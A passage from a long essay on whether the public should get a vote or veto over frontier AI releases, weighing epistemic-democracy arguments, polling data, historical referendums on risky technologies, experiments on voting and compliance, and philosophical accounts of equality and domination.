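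Landemore infers that a group's intelligence depends at least as much on how differently its members think as on their individual ability. In politics, nobody knows in advance whose experience will matter, so she thinks it is safest to include everyone, or to choose people by lot when there are too many for a discussion. One of her examples is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people really hold a switchblade. On a panel about Astra, a nurse who has worked through a cyberattack might know that the hospital's backup plan relies on a phone system that fails at the same time.

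The mathematician Abigail Thompson has disputed whether Hong and Page's result has any bearing on diversity in real groups. The result is also hard to apply to safety trade-offs, because in the model all the solvers agree on which of two solutions is better, and the only difficulty is finding good ones. The programmer and the patient could exchange everything they know and still disagree about whether a full release is better than a restricted one.

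Even if Landemore is right, her argument supports listening to a varied group more directly than it supports giving that group power. OpenAI could invite the nurse to speak, learn about the phone system and still make the decision itself. To justify decision power on these grounds, someone would have to show that a company tends to ignore such advice when it is expensive to follow, or that people contribute less when they know the company can set their views aside.

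The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks that most people should have less political power than they do now. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that voters know little about politics because learning takes time and a single vote almost never changes the result, and that many of those who know more behave like sports fans, collecting facts that favor their side. He compares the electorate to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. Just as the defendant would not have to accept that verdict, he argues, citizens have a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions by incompetent voters. He proposes several forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, such as requiring people to pass an exam to vote, or giving extra votes to those who pass.

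A release that could cause a catastrophe is the kind of high-stakes decision Brennan has in mind, and few voters have studied how AI safeguards fail. But his explanation of voter ignorance applies mainly to mass elections. A member of a 100-person panel has a real chance of changing its decision, so she has much more reason to read the evidence than one voter among 150 million. So Brennan's argument is stronger against a national referendum on Astra than against a panel chosen by lot.

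Knowledge does not make people impartial either, as Brennan's well-informed sports fans show. The people who know the most about Astra work for OpenAI, and many of them own shares in it. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others but still rejects epistocracy, because nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the better judges are. An exam to select who decides on AI releases would face this problem, because an engineer, an economist and a hospital administrator would each write different questions, and whoever chose the questions would have a good deal of influence over who passed.

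### Letting experts estimate and the public decide

A popular compromise gives the public and experts the parts of the decision that suit them. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes that the public define the values and priorities while experts handle the technical implementation. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, also argues for combining expert knowledge with public participation. She notes that scientists establish facts by testing, not by voting, but that many decisions about AI concern its effects on privacy or work, which people can understand without much technical training.

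In the release example, this arrangement would prevent the public's mistake. The public would set the limit at 1 in 2,000, and experts would estimate the risk at 1 in 10,000. The release would therefore go ahead, even though most people had imagined a much greater danger. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the same limit would stop the developer from releasing.

When experts disagree, the decision under this arrangement can depend on how officials combine their estimates. Suppose half the experts put the risk at 1 in 10,000 and the other half at 1 in 500. The ordinary average is about 1 in 950, which exceeds the public's limit and blocks the release. Forecasters sometimes prefer a geometric mean when estimates differ by large factors. That mean is about 1 in 2,200, which is within the limit, so the release goes ahead. No test of the model can settle which average is right. A cautious public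 might prefer to act on the higher estimate, in which case it needs to control how officials combine the estimates as well as the limit.

Disagreement on this scale is realistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38 percent, about an eighth as much, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The risk of a single release may be easier to estimate than the risk of extinction over decades, but that estimate also concerns an event that has never happened.

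Even an agreed estimate contains value judgments, including the choice of unit. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the example of American coal mines, which became safer between 1950 and 1970 measured by deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by deaths per miner. Both figures were accurate. An AI developer could similarly report serious incidents per million users or per year, and a rapidly growing product might look safer per user while harming more people each year.

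Some decisions that seem technical also involve value trade-offs. Ter-Minassian cites Covid lockdowns as a case where epidemiologists' expertise had to take precedence over public opinion. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, but they had no special skill in deciding how many months of education children should lose to prevent them. The example therefore better supports separating the two questions than leaving both to experts.

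The public also can't choose a single limit on acceptable risk for every release. If the release in the example brought other people only $1 billion in benefits instead of $10 billion, their limit would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000. A developer that exaggerated the benefits could therefore get a riskier model approved without altering the safety tests. People would have to say how the acceptable risk changes with the benefit, and someone independent would have to estimate both the risk and the benefit of each release.

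Independence also matters for trust. People who believe the risk is 1 in 1,000 have little reason to accept an estimate of 1 in 10,000 from a company that expects to earn $4 billion from the release. Rose mentions a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts to deal with AI safeguards more than they trusted the federal government or industry. The division of labor seems workable when independent testers broadly agree on an estimate and have told the public what it leaves out. When they disagree, the public has to judge part of the technical dispute, or at least decide which side gets the benefit of the doubt.

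### What people say in surveys

Surveys show how much risk people might accept in such a decision. In May 2026, 71 percent of Americans told the Economist and YouGov that AI was developing too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a September poll, only half of voters thought so (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). In early October, the Los Angeles Times reported that 64 percent thought so in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, while 27 percent called the pace about right and 8 percent too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

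Opinion probably did not fall by 21 points over the summer and then mostly recover within weeks. The September poll surveyed voters, the October poll surveyed all adults, and each pollster wrote its own question. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to give random halves of the same sample different versions of the question. Still, differences this large are a good reason not to treat any one percentage as the public's opinion.

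Questions about a pause give steadier results:

- Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults in July and August 2025. It told them that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". In response, 67 percent were in favor, 16 percent were opposed and 17 percent were not sure.
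- In October 2025, 64 percent of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute that Public Citizen, an advocacy group, lists. The institute had campaigned for a pause itself.
- The 63 percent support for a pause that Austin cites comes from a 2026 Wall Street Journal poll.

These questions make a pause sound as if it has few downsides. Verasight's question mentioned experts who supported the idea, but not that a pause would delay new medicines or that a rival country might keep developing AI. Respondents may also not have realized how long a pause could last if AI had to be proven safe first. Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological risks, for example, ended without a clear answer.

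In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults on September 16–18, 2026, very few wanted to stop AI development completely, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026; margin of error 2.5 points). Respondents wanted to slow development down. They also expected medical breakthroughs and thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is hard to do while slowing down unless China slows down too. The Future of Life Institute's survey had a similar pattern. In that survey, 17 percent said that nobody should ever build expert-level AI, and 5 percent wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

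Some poll questions about priorities hardly pose a trade-off. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation, but respondents could call both important without giving anything up. A May 2026 Fox News poll asked registered voters to choose, and most wanted protecting the public interest to take priority over promoting innovation, as Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports. Because almost nobody is against the public interest, that result is less informative than Austin's figure of 86 percent for independent safety standards, which came from a poll that mentioned slower progress as a downside.

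Even then, the answers mix people's tolerance for risk with their doubts about the benefits. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. Someone who expects no benefit should reject any added risk. She may be no more cautious than Sam Altman but disagree with him about how useful the technology will be to her.

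The best evidence that people respond to the terms of a trade-off comes from a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries. Social Europe (2026) reports the results but dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and 2024–2025 in another. A majority in every country wanted an independent authority for generative AI, from about 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in the United Kingdom. The survey then asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers, under three scenarios. Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses brought companies no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared as well.

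People across the political spectrum relaxed their demands when the new technology created jobs, and the scenario affected their answers at least as much as ideology did. This is consistent with people weighing harms against benefits, and it is evidence against the idea that the public will oppose AI on any terms. However, job loss is a familiar harm, and the survey had no question about whether people would accept a small chance of a catastrophe in return for better medicines. It is much harder to have a sensible intuition about the difference between a 1 in 2,000 and a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and two people who both favor a pause might differ by that much in the risk they would accept.

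### What citizens decided about hazardous technology

Survey respondents aren't responsible for the consequences of their answers. Citizens have occasionally had real influence over a dangerous technology, and their decisions in those cases give a better idea than surveys do of how they might use power over AI.

In 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some biologists, including some on Harvard's faculty, feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. After heated public hearings, the city council obtained a moratorium on the riskier experiments, and the city manager appointed a review board of local residents who did not work in the field. The board included a nurse who was also a nun, a physician and the owner of a heating-oil business.

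The board questioned scientists on both sides for months and staged a trial-style debate between them. In January 1977, its members unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal safety guidelines, with additional precautions such as a city committee to oversee the laboratories and a member of the public on each institution's safety committee. The council adopted an ordinance along these lines in February.

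With hindsight, the board judged well. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research, and the federal government relaxed its own guidelines within a few years. The city's caution delayed Harvard by about seven months, and Cambridge went on to become one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. The board was formally only advisory, but its members knew that the council was ready to ban the work and would probably follow their advice. They also had much more time than most voters spend on a question, and experts from both camps lived nearby. The Cambridge case shows that laypeople can handle a technical dispute under good conditions, but one success is not enough to estimate how often they would.

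On November 5, 1978, Austria held a binding national vote on whether to start a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. Voters rejected it by 50.5 percent to 49.5 percent, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Austria never switched the reactor on, and in December its parliament banned nuclear power.

It is hard to know what those voters thought about the risk, because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported the plant and hinted that he might resign if he lost. That gave some of his opponents a reason to vote against it even if they did not mind nuclear power. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 convinced many Austrians that they had chosen correctly, but the Chernobyl reactor had a different design and lacked the strong containment building of Western plants. The ballot also did not specify what would replace the plant's electricity. Part of the replacement was a coal-fired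 plant that utilities built a few kilometers away, at Dürnrohr.

Swiss voters have decided on gene technology twice. In June 1998, two-thirds rejected an initiative to ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified animals and plants. Drug companies and scientists had warned that it would cripple medical research. In November 2005, 55.7 percent approved a much narrower measure, a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. The moratorium did not restrict research, and parliament has extended it repeatedly.

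The two results are consistent if voters were comparing risks with benefits. The 1998 ban might have denied them new treatments, whereas few Swiss consumers expected any benefit from modified maize. A national research program later found no evidence that the crops harmed health or the environment, but it also expected only small economic gains for Swiss farmers, so the moratorium was probably unnecessary but cost farmers little. Less flattering explanations are that industry spent heavily on the 1998 campaign and that many farmers supported the 2005 moratorium because it helped them market their products as free of gene technology. Either way, Swiss voters neither accepted nor rejected the technology wholesale, and a time limit let them be cautious without deciding permanently.

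### Germany's costly caution

Germany's nuclear phase-out is a much more expensive example. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and two more by 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used hourly data on power plants to predict what each plant would have produced if those ten reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imported electricity had filled most of the gap. It estimated the cost to Germans at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Even the highest estimates of the savings from reduced accident risk and waste disposal were far smaller.

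The widely repeated figure of 1,100 additional deaths a year, cited in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, comes from the working paper. The published version, Jarvis (2022), *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, gives a more cautious range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so the earlier death toll may also be too high. Most of the cost still comes from air pollution, and policymakers would still have had to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the closures were worth it. In the release example, the public likewise overestimates the danger of a rare accident and gives up a larger, less dramatic benefit.

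The German public's role in this choice is debatable. There was no referendum. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had negotiated a phase-out around 2000. Angela Merkel's government then extended the life of the newer reactors, but reversed course under strong public pressure after Fukushima, when an estimated 250,000 people protested across the country. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of residents supported the phase-out. But nobody had asked the public to choose between the reactors and the additional coal pollution. The government could also have closed coal plants first, which a public worried about its health might well have preferred.

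Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that Germany's nuclear phase-out stayed popular partly because the danger of a nuclear accident is much more visible than the danger of pollution from coal. Many Germans remembered the fear that followed Chernobyl, whereas nobody can attribute a particular death from lung disease to a particular power station. The companies that lost reactors had little reason to publicize the pollution either. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, the four big nuclear operators also owned coal plants, so the switch to coal did not hurt them much, while higher prices cost consumers about $1.6 billion a year.

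The people who lose from a blocked AI release would be just as hard to identify. A patient who dies a year before a delayed medicine arrives will not know that a model could have helped find it sooner. Unlike the German utilities, an AI developer has a strong incentive to publicize such losses and to exaggerate them. A panel deciding on a release would therefore need an independent estimate of the harm from delay, including harm from whatever people would use instead, alongside the estimate of the accident risk.

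## What changes when people have voted on a rule themselves

If a public panel would have placed the same restrictions on GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI did, giving the panel a veto would not have made the release safer or better judged. Some economists and psychologists think the vote could still have been worth holding, because people follow a rule more willingly and resent its burdens less when they helped make it. Voting itself would cause this benefit, so a forecast of the panel's verdict could not produce it.

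### Why a rule might work better after a vote

In one study, farmers broke irrigation rules less often when they had written the rules themselves. In another, Swiss cantons with more democratic participation had less tax evasion. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), who cite both findings in *Institutions and Behavior*, point out that such comparisons do not show that participation caused the good behavior. There are at least three possible explanations:

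- **A better rule.** Farmers know where the water runs short, so they may write more sensible rules than an official would.
- **A different group.** Farmers who already trust each other may be more likely both to write rules together and to keep them.
- **An effect of voting itself.** The same farmers might follow the same rule less faithfully if an official had imposed it.

If the benefit comes only from farmers writing better rules, the same rules written by an expert would work just as well. If it comes from differences that already existed between the groups, holding a vote would not help a group whose members distrust each other. If everyone could predict the result of a vote, the effect of voting itself would be the only reason to hold it.

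### An experiment that overrode some of the votes

To isolate this effect, Dal Bó and colleagues put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four and had them play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Two players who cooperated earned $1 each, and two who defected earned 80 cents each. If only one defected, that player earned $1.20 and the other earned 20 cents, so defecting paid better whatever the partner did.

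After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would cut the $1.20 to 96 cents, so that cheating a cooperative partner no longer paid. But cooperating still paid only for players who were at least about 94 percent sure that their partner would cooperate too, so the fine worked well only if players trusted each other.

The computer then selected at random whether to count a group's votes. If the votes didn't count, it selected at random whether to impose the fine and notified the players that their group had not made the choice. Some students who had voted for the fine therefore got it because their group had chosen it, and others got it because the computer had imposed it. Both sets of students faced the same rule and had voted the same way, so a difference in their behavior could not be explained by a better rule or a different kind of person. The table shows the share who cooperated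 in the first round after the vote.

| How the student had voted | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine | Group rejected the fine | Computer left out the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| All students | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

People who had voted for the fine cooperated much more when their group chose it than when the computer imposed it, even though they got the rule they had voted for in both cases. People who had voted against it cooperated equally often either way, although in some later rounds they too cooperated more in groups that had chosen the fine, partly because they met more cooperative partners.

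Comparing 72 percent with 50 percent would overstate the effect of voting, because supporters made up 76 percent of the students in groups that chose the fine but only 52 percent in groups where the computer imposed it. Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute 66 percent of that gap to the fine itself, 8 percent to differences between the groups and 26 percent to the students having chosen the fine.

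People also learn from a vote that others support the rule, but they could learn that more easily from a poll. In additional sessions with 148 students, the computer overrode most votes, but players learned roughly how their group had voted. Supporters who learned that at least two of the four members had wanted the fine cooperated 62.5 percent of the time, still far below 82 percent. By this measure, the information accounts for only about a fifth of the effect.

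### Later experiments

The students may also have been annoyed that the computer ignored their votes. If so, the experiment partly measured the harm of overriding a vote rather than the benefit of holding one. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) raise this problem in *The Democracy Effect* and propose a method that needs no votes from the comparison groups. They average the cooperation rates of supporters and opponents in groups that chose the rule, weighting each by its share of all participants. With the figures above, this average is about 63 percent after a vote, compared with 50 percent cooperation when the computer imposed the fine.

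The new method confirmed the effect in the 2010 data, but the comparison groups had still seen the computer override their votes. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei also ran a new experiment in which people added two-digit numbers, either for a fixed sum or for a payment per correct answer. Some groups voted on the payment scheme, while the computer chose it for others. Voting made no difference to the number of correct answers. The researchers suggest that the effect may depend on people having to anticipate what others will do, which mattered in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the adding task.

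Other experiments on cooperation also give mixed results. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, a review by Markussen and Tyran (2023), lists more than 20 papers with positive effects, 11 with mixed or statistically insignificant effects, and several with negative effects on some participants. They conclude that the benefit "cannot be considered a stylized fact", meaning a regularity researchers can take for granted. Some of the positive results may reflect differences between groups, because not every experiment controlled for them as carefully as the one at Brown.

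Three findings in the review matter for a public vote on AI. In an experiment by Gallier, voting for penalties made supporters cooperate more but made outvoted opponents cooperate less by about as much, so cooperation did not rise overall. A Swiss experiment found that mild penalties worked better after a vote, but when other researchers repeated it in China, people cooperated more under rules the experimenters had imposed. In an experiment by Jensen and Markussen, voting had a much stronger effect in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. Markussen and Tyran say little is known about large electorates, and a national vote on Astra would involve more than 100 million people.

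The people who most need a rule may be bad at making one. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted participants into cooperative and uncooperative groups based on how they had played an earlier game. The uncooperative groups cooperated at high levels when the experimenters imposed rules with heavy punishments, but not when those groups could vote on how the rules developed.

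### Village projects in Indonesia

In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) ran a field experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were due to receive public works such as roads, sanitation and water supplies. He randomly assigned the villages to choose their projects either at meetings of representatives or by a direct vote. In villages that held a direct vote, about 80 percent of villagers voted, roughly 20 times as many people as usually took part in the meetings.

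The plebiscites had only small effects on which projects the villages chose, though there was some evidence that projects chosen by women went to poorer areas. Villagers' attitudes changed far more. Villagers who had a plebiscite were much more satisfied, knew more about the project, expected greater benefits from it and said they were more willing to contribute to it.

The villages that held a plebiscite were chosen at random, so pre-existing differences between villages are unlikely to explain the results. Better projects don't explain them very convincingly either, since the projects were so similar. But most of these results are based on what villagers said, and people who say they will help build a road do not always do it. Markussen and Tyran also list a comparable experiment in Afghanistan among the mixed or insignificant results.

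### Being heard without deciding

Much of the psychological research on fair procedures is about having a voice, which can mean only a chance to speak before somebody else decides. In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker staged legal disputes and varied how much control the parties had over presenting their case. Participants tended to rate a procedure as fairer when the parties had more control, even if they lost. Tom Tyler later interviewed Chicago residents about the police and courts. Those who considered the authorities legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and their sense of legitimacy depended more on fair treatment than on winning. People who already respect the law may also remember their treatment as fairer, so Tyler's survey is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment would be.

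Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, take two lessons from this literature. People want a voice, and they want decision-makers to be willing to consider their needs and to show that they are. People can have both without the power to decide. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students rated a procedure as fairer when they could comment on the goals for a task, even if the experimenter had already set them, though commenting beforehand had a stronger effect. If the aim is only to make people feel fairly treated, a well-run consultation might therefore achieve much of what a veto would.

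*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) studied groups that used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make participants see it as fairer. Their fairness ratings rose when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and replace the algorithm's choice, although 80 percent of the groups kept the original one.

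Wielinga and Buijsman suggest that people valued the discussion and seeing for themselves that there was no better division. But they also allow for a simpler explanation, that participants approved of the algorithm's division because they realized it was the best available. If so, control helped because it let people check the answer. Checking would be much harder to reproduce for AI safety, because members of the public cannot try out several release policies and see which one avoids a catastrophe.

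### Where public cooperation would make AI safer

Voting seems most likely to help with limits that depend on many people choosing to comply. Some of Astra's users will look for ways around its cyber restrictions, or lend their accounts to people who should not have access. If users had voted on the restrictions, those who supported them might be more careful. But 18 percent of the Brown students who had voted for the fine and won still defected in the next round. If 10,000 people are willing to misuse a model and a vote persuades half of them not to, the other 5,000 can still use it to attack hospitals.

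These findings are hardest to apply to the developer, because the students voted on a rule for themselves, whereas a public vote would bind a company that was outvoted or had no vote. If its managers react like Gallier's outvoted opponents, they may comply less willingly than they would with a regulator's rule. A public veto would therefore need inspections and penalties. Dal Bó and colleagues think their findings may be relevant to worker participation in firms, so engineers who helped write a rule about isolating dangerous models might follow it more reliably. That would be a reason to give staff a say, but it has little bearing on whether the public should have one.

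Incident reporting depends on goodwill too. A hospital that reports an intrusion by an AI agent takes on extra work and perhaps embarrassment, while other hospitals get most of the benefit. Its report is also more useful if others report, because investigators can then spot a pattern. Reporting therefore resembles the prisoner's dilemma, where voting helped, more than the adding task, where it did not. This is speculative, since none of these experiments measured reporting. A legal duty to report might also achieve more than a vote.

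Public acceptance could matter a great deal when a government delays a useful model, because the government will face pressure to give in. The Indonesian results suggest that people might be more patient with a delay they had chosen. But a close vote leaves many people dissatisfied and may not end the argument. In 1980, two years after Austrians narrowly rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, more than 400,000 of them signed a petition to lift the ban on nuclear power, though the ban survived.

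Participation might also reduce backlash against the industry. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) argues that public tolerance of AI laboratories is under strain, citing the growing opposition to data centers, and warns of a possible mass movement against AI. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected citizens to choose the documents that set out the values of AI models eligible for federal contracts. Most villagers voted in the Indonesian plebiscites, but a council of that size would include only about one in every 2.6 million American adults. Everyone else would have to accept a decision by strangers, which may not have the same effect as voting. Also, people who oppose a data center because of their electricity bills may not care who chose the model's values.

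Less backlash also may not make AI safer. Although protest can stop a useful project, it can also force a company to fix a dangerous one. If taking part in a decision makes people more content with the same safeguards, a developer may face less pressure to improve them.

None of these effects would prevent an accident inside a laboratory. The chance that an engineer sets up a test environment incorrectly and a model gets out depends on the isolation, the monitoring and the engineer's care. If the public and the company would have required the same precautions, a vote leaves that risk unchanged. The public could reduce the risk by demanding stronger isolation, but the benefit would then come from a better rule. Public cooperation becomes useful only once the model is out, for example if thousands of organizations have to disconnect their systems at short notice.

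### Earned and manufactured acceptance

If people accept decisions more readily after someone has listened to them, a company can try to win that acceptance without giving up any power. It could fix a release date, hold public meetings about the release and then publish a report on how carefully it listened. The 1990 experiment suggests this might work to some extent, since students valued commenting on a decision that was already final.

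People react badly to some defects in a procedure when they know about them. In *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance*, Apffelstaedt and Freundt (2018) ran online elections in which participants had to pay to make their vote count, were offered money to vote differently, or could not vote if their household income was low. Compliance with the elected rules fell significantly, including among people the corruption had not directly affected, but only when the rules called for helping others, as safety rules often do. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a study by Martin and Waldman in which people did not accept algorithmic decisions made on arbitrary or morally dubious grounds, even when the result was favorable. However, a company running a sham consultation would try to hide its defects.

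One way to detect a sham consultation is to look for decisions that the company disliked but carried out anyway. In the study by Lee and colleagues, a fifth of the groups changed the algorithm's division, which makes it credible that the others could have done so. If a developer's consultations always end in support for its plans, the public may agree with it, or the developer may be ignoring or steering the answers. Outsiders could tell more easily if the developer gave its intended decision to an independent body before the consultation. A later change to that decision would suggest that the public had some influence.

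Researchers could also test whether acceptance depends on people not knowing how the process was run. They could give a random half of survey respondents these facts: who chose the question, who paid for the process, what evidence the participants lacked and whether the company was free to ignore them. If approval was much lower in that half, the company would have manufactured much of the approval. Approval that held up would be more likely to have been earned, although people can also knowingly accept an unfair process because they like the result.

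A separate experiment could describe the same consultation to everyone but vary the safeguards it produced. If respondents approved of weak safeguards as readily as strong ones, their approval would be a poor guide to safety, even if the consultation had been honest. The Indonesian villagers became much more satisfied with nearly the same projects without anyone deceiving them.

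## Political equality, domination and consent to risk

Several philosophers would see a reason for a public veto over GPT-6 Astra even if it made the model no safer and the public no happier with its safeguards. They object to a few company leaders deciding which dangers everyone else has to live with. But they disagree about why this is wrong, and some of their arguments call for much less than a public vote on each release.

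### Equality that people can see

Thomas Christiano defends democracy as just in itself in *The Constitution of Equality*, whose central idea is that ordinary people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, summarizes the argument roughly as follows:

1. Justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally.
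2. The members' interests conflict, and they disagree about what justice requires.
3. Each member has a fundamental interest in others respecting her judgment when they disagree.
4. Society must therefore treat its members as equals in a way that they can all recognize, even while they disagree about which laws are just.
5. An equal say in lawmaking does this, provided that everyone also has basic liberties and an economic minimum.

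On Christiano's view, the dialysis patient needs others to respect her judgment even if OpenAI's staff are looking after her interests, partly because people's judgments are biased. Mill made a similar point about well-meaning rulers. The patient cannot check whether OpenAI's engineers have corrected for their bias. If she had an equal vote, she could at least see that her judgment counted as much as anyone else's, even if she lost.

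Christiano's argument is about laws, though, and releasing a product is not lawmaking. He thinks equal votes are particularly suitable where people have roughly equal stakes. The clearest case is what he calls a common world, in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. He thinks many modern states come close because so much depends on their shared laws, schools and courts.

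People would also have fairly equal stakes in an AI accident that could kill nearly everyone. Their stakes in the cyber risk from Astra are less equal, since an attack on a hospital might kill the patient without affecting the programmer. The argument is therefore stronger for the existential threats in Anthropic's policy than for most of the harm Astra might do. Christiano accepts that democracy can be intrinsically just outside a common world, but considers those cases less clear.

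Equal votes can also be unfair to a minority with unusually high stakes. Christiano thinks a democracy loses its authority if a significant group never, or almost never, gets its way. People who depend on hospital equipment could become such a group if a healthy majority kept approving risky releases. He proposes partial autonomy and strong consultation rights for persistent minorities. Patients might be guaranteed a minimum level of protection that no vote on a release could take away.

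Christiano does not think people need to vote on everything that affects them. A democratic society can leave many choices to private individuals and companies, within laws that everyone had an equal say in making. His argument therefore supports democratic control of the rules for releasing frontier AI models more clearly than a public vote on each release.

### Rank and dependence

Niko Kolodny objects to social hierarchy more directly. His *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* distinguishes three complaints: that someone should have made your situation better, that someone invaded your body or property, and that you rank below another person. If Astra's safeguards are poor, the dialysis patient can complain that OpenAI should have improved them. Even if they are excellent, she might complain that a few people hold power over her that she does not hold over them.

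Kolodny separates these complaints by asking whether a worker could have the same objection without a boss. A self-employed worker can face the same dangerous conditions as an employee, so the danger itself is not an objection to having a boss. Similarly, if a software fault that nobody chose closed the patient's hospital for a week, she would be in just as much danger, but no one would have decided that she should accept that danger.

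On Kolodny's account, relations of inferiority hold only between human beings, so it makes no sense to ask whether you are the equal of Procter & Gamble. But people can gain power over others through their positions in an organization, so the patient's complaint could be against Sam Altman and the other leaders who approve OpenAI's safeguards. Kolodny also requires the relation to be lasting, and it plausibly is, since the same leaders decide on one model after another. He counts shaping someone's environment as a form of power, and releasing a model that could attack her hospital seems to qualify.

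A boss may face the same competitive pressure as a self-employed worker. Kolodny notes that a boss who alone made the work safer might go out of business. The complaint about danger is then better directed at whoever can hold all the competing firms to a standard, such as the state. Anthropic cited its rivals when it dropped its promise to pause. If the company was right that it could not realistically act alone, people's complaint about the danger is partly against their governments for failing to bind every developer.

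Kolodny has also argued that if a decision procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say. OpenAI could meet that condition by deciding each release with a coin toss, since nobody would then have more influence than anyone else. So his objection to hierarchy explains why a few leaders should not decide, but does not by itself show why the public should. The obvious reason to prefer a public vote to a coin toss is that voters can respond to evidence about the model, which is partly an argument about results.

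In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his master never interferes with him, because the master could start at any time. One person dominates another, in Pettit's sense, when he can interfere in the other's choices and the other has no control over how he uses that power. A kind master still dominates his slave, because the slave depends on his remaining kind.

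OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the restraint of the kind master. The decision protected the public, but people still depended on the company to make a similar choice next time. If Pettit's argument applies here, a developer with a perfect safety record could still dominate the people it might endanger.

The comparison is imperfect because the master can interfere on purpose. Pettit says interference has to be more or less intentional, and OpenAI does not intend anyone to use Astra to close a hospital. Knowingly exposing people to a danger they cannot refuse may be close enough to intentional interference. But if every such danger counted, motorists would dominate every pedestrian on their route, and domination would no longer be a particularly serious charge.

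Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, considers domination an unstable mixture of two concerns, one about protection from invasion and the other about social hierarchy. If he is right, better computer security could address the concern about invasion, and only the concern about hierarchy would be a reason to change who decides.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that citizens should share control over their government equally, partly by being able to contest its decisions. For AI, a law could let people at risk challenge a release before an independent tribunal with the power to stop it. OpenAI's leaders would then no longer have uncontrolled power, even without a public vote on the release. A panel that could only advise OpenAI would leave that power uncontrolled, even if the company listened to it.

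### Whether anyone has a right to a share of power

Richard Arneson denies that people have any right to political power apart from its results. He argues that birth gives ordinary citizens no right to an equal vote, just as it gives nobles no right to rule. Because a vote is a share of power over other people, he thinks someone should have it only to the extent that giving it to her has the best consequences overall.

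Suppose a public vote on AI releases would lead to 200 deaths a year, and an expert regulator would reduce the number to 100 without any other loss. Arneson would choose the regulator. Anyone who insists on the vote has to explain to the 100 additional people who would die each year why their fellow citizens' share of power is worth their lives. The intrinsic arguments seem weakest in cases like this, where everyone agrees on what counts as a better result.

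But people often disagree about that, and Christiano's argument starts there. A regulator weighing deaths from cyberattacks against delays to new medicines needs a view of how much each matters. If he imposes his own view, he treats his judgment as superior to everyone else's. Arneson could reply that a vote also imposes the winners' view on the losers, and that a correct standard remains correct when most people reject it. Both points are true, but the losers of a vote had the same chance as the winners to influence the standard, while people under the regulator's standard had none.

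Kolodny's objection to hierarchy is harder to separate from results. Arneson could agree that ranking below others is bad for people and add it to the list of consequences. He would then want to reduce hierarchy by whatever means worked best, so he would prefer a heavy tax on AI fortunes to a public veto if the tax made society more equal. For Kolodny, though, an equal say in decisions is part of what it means for people to be equals, and the tax would give the patient no more influence over OpenAI's next release.

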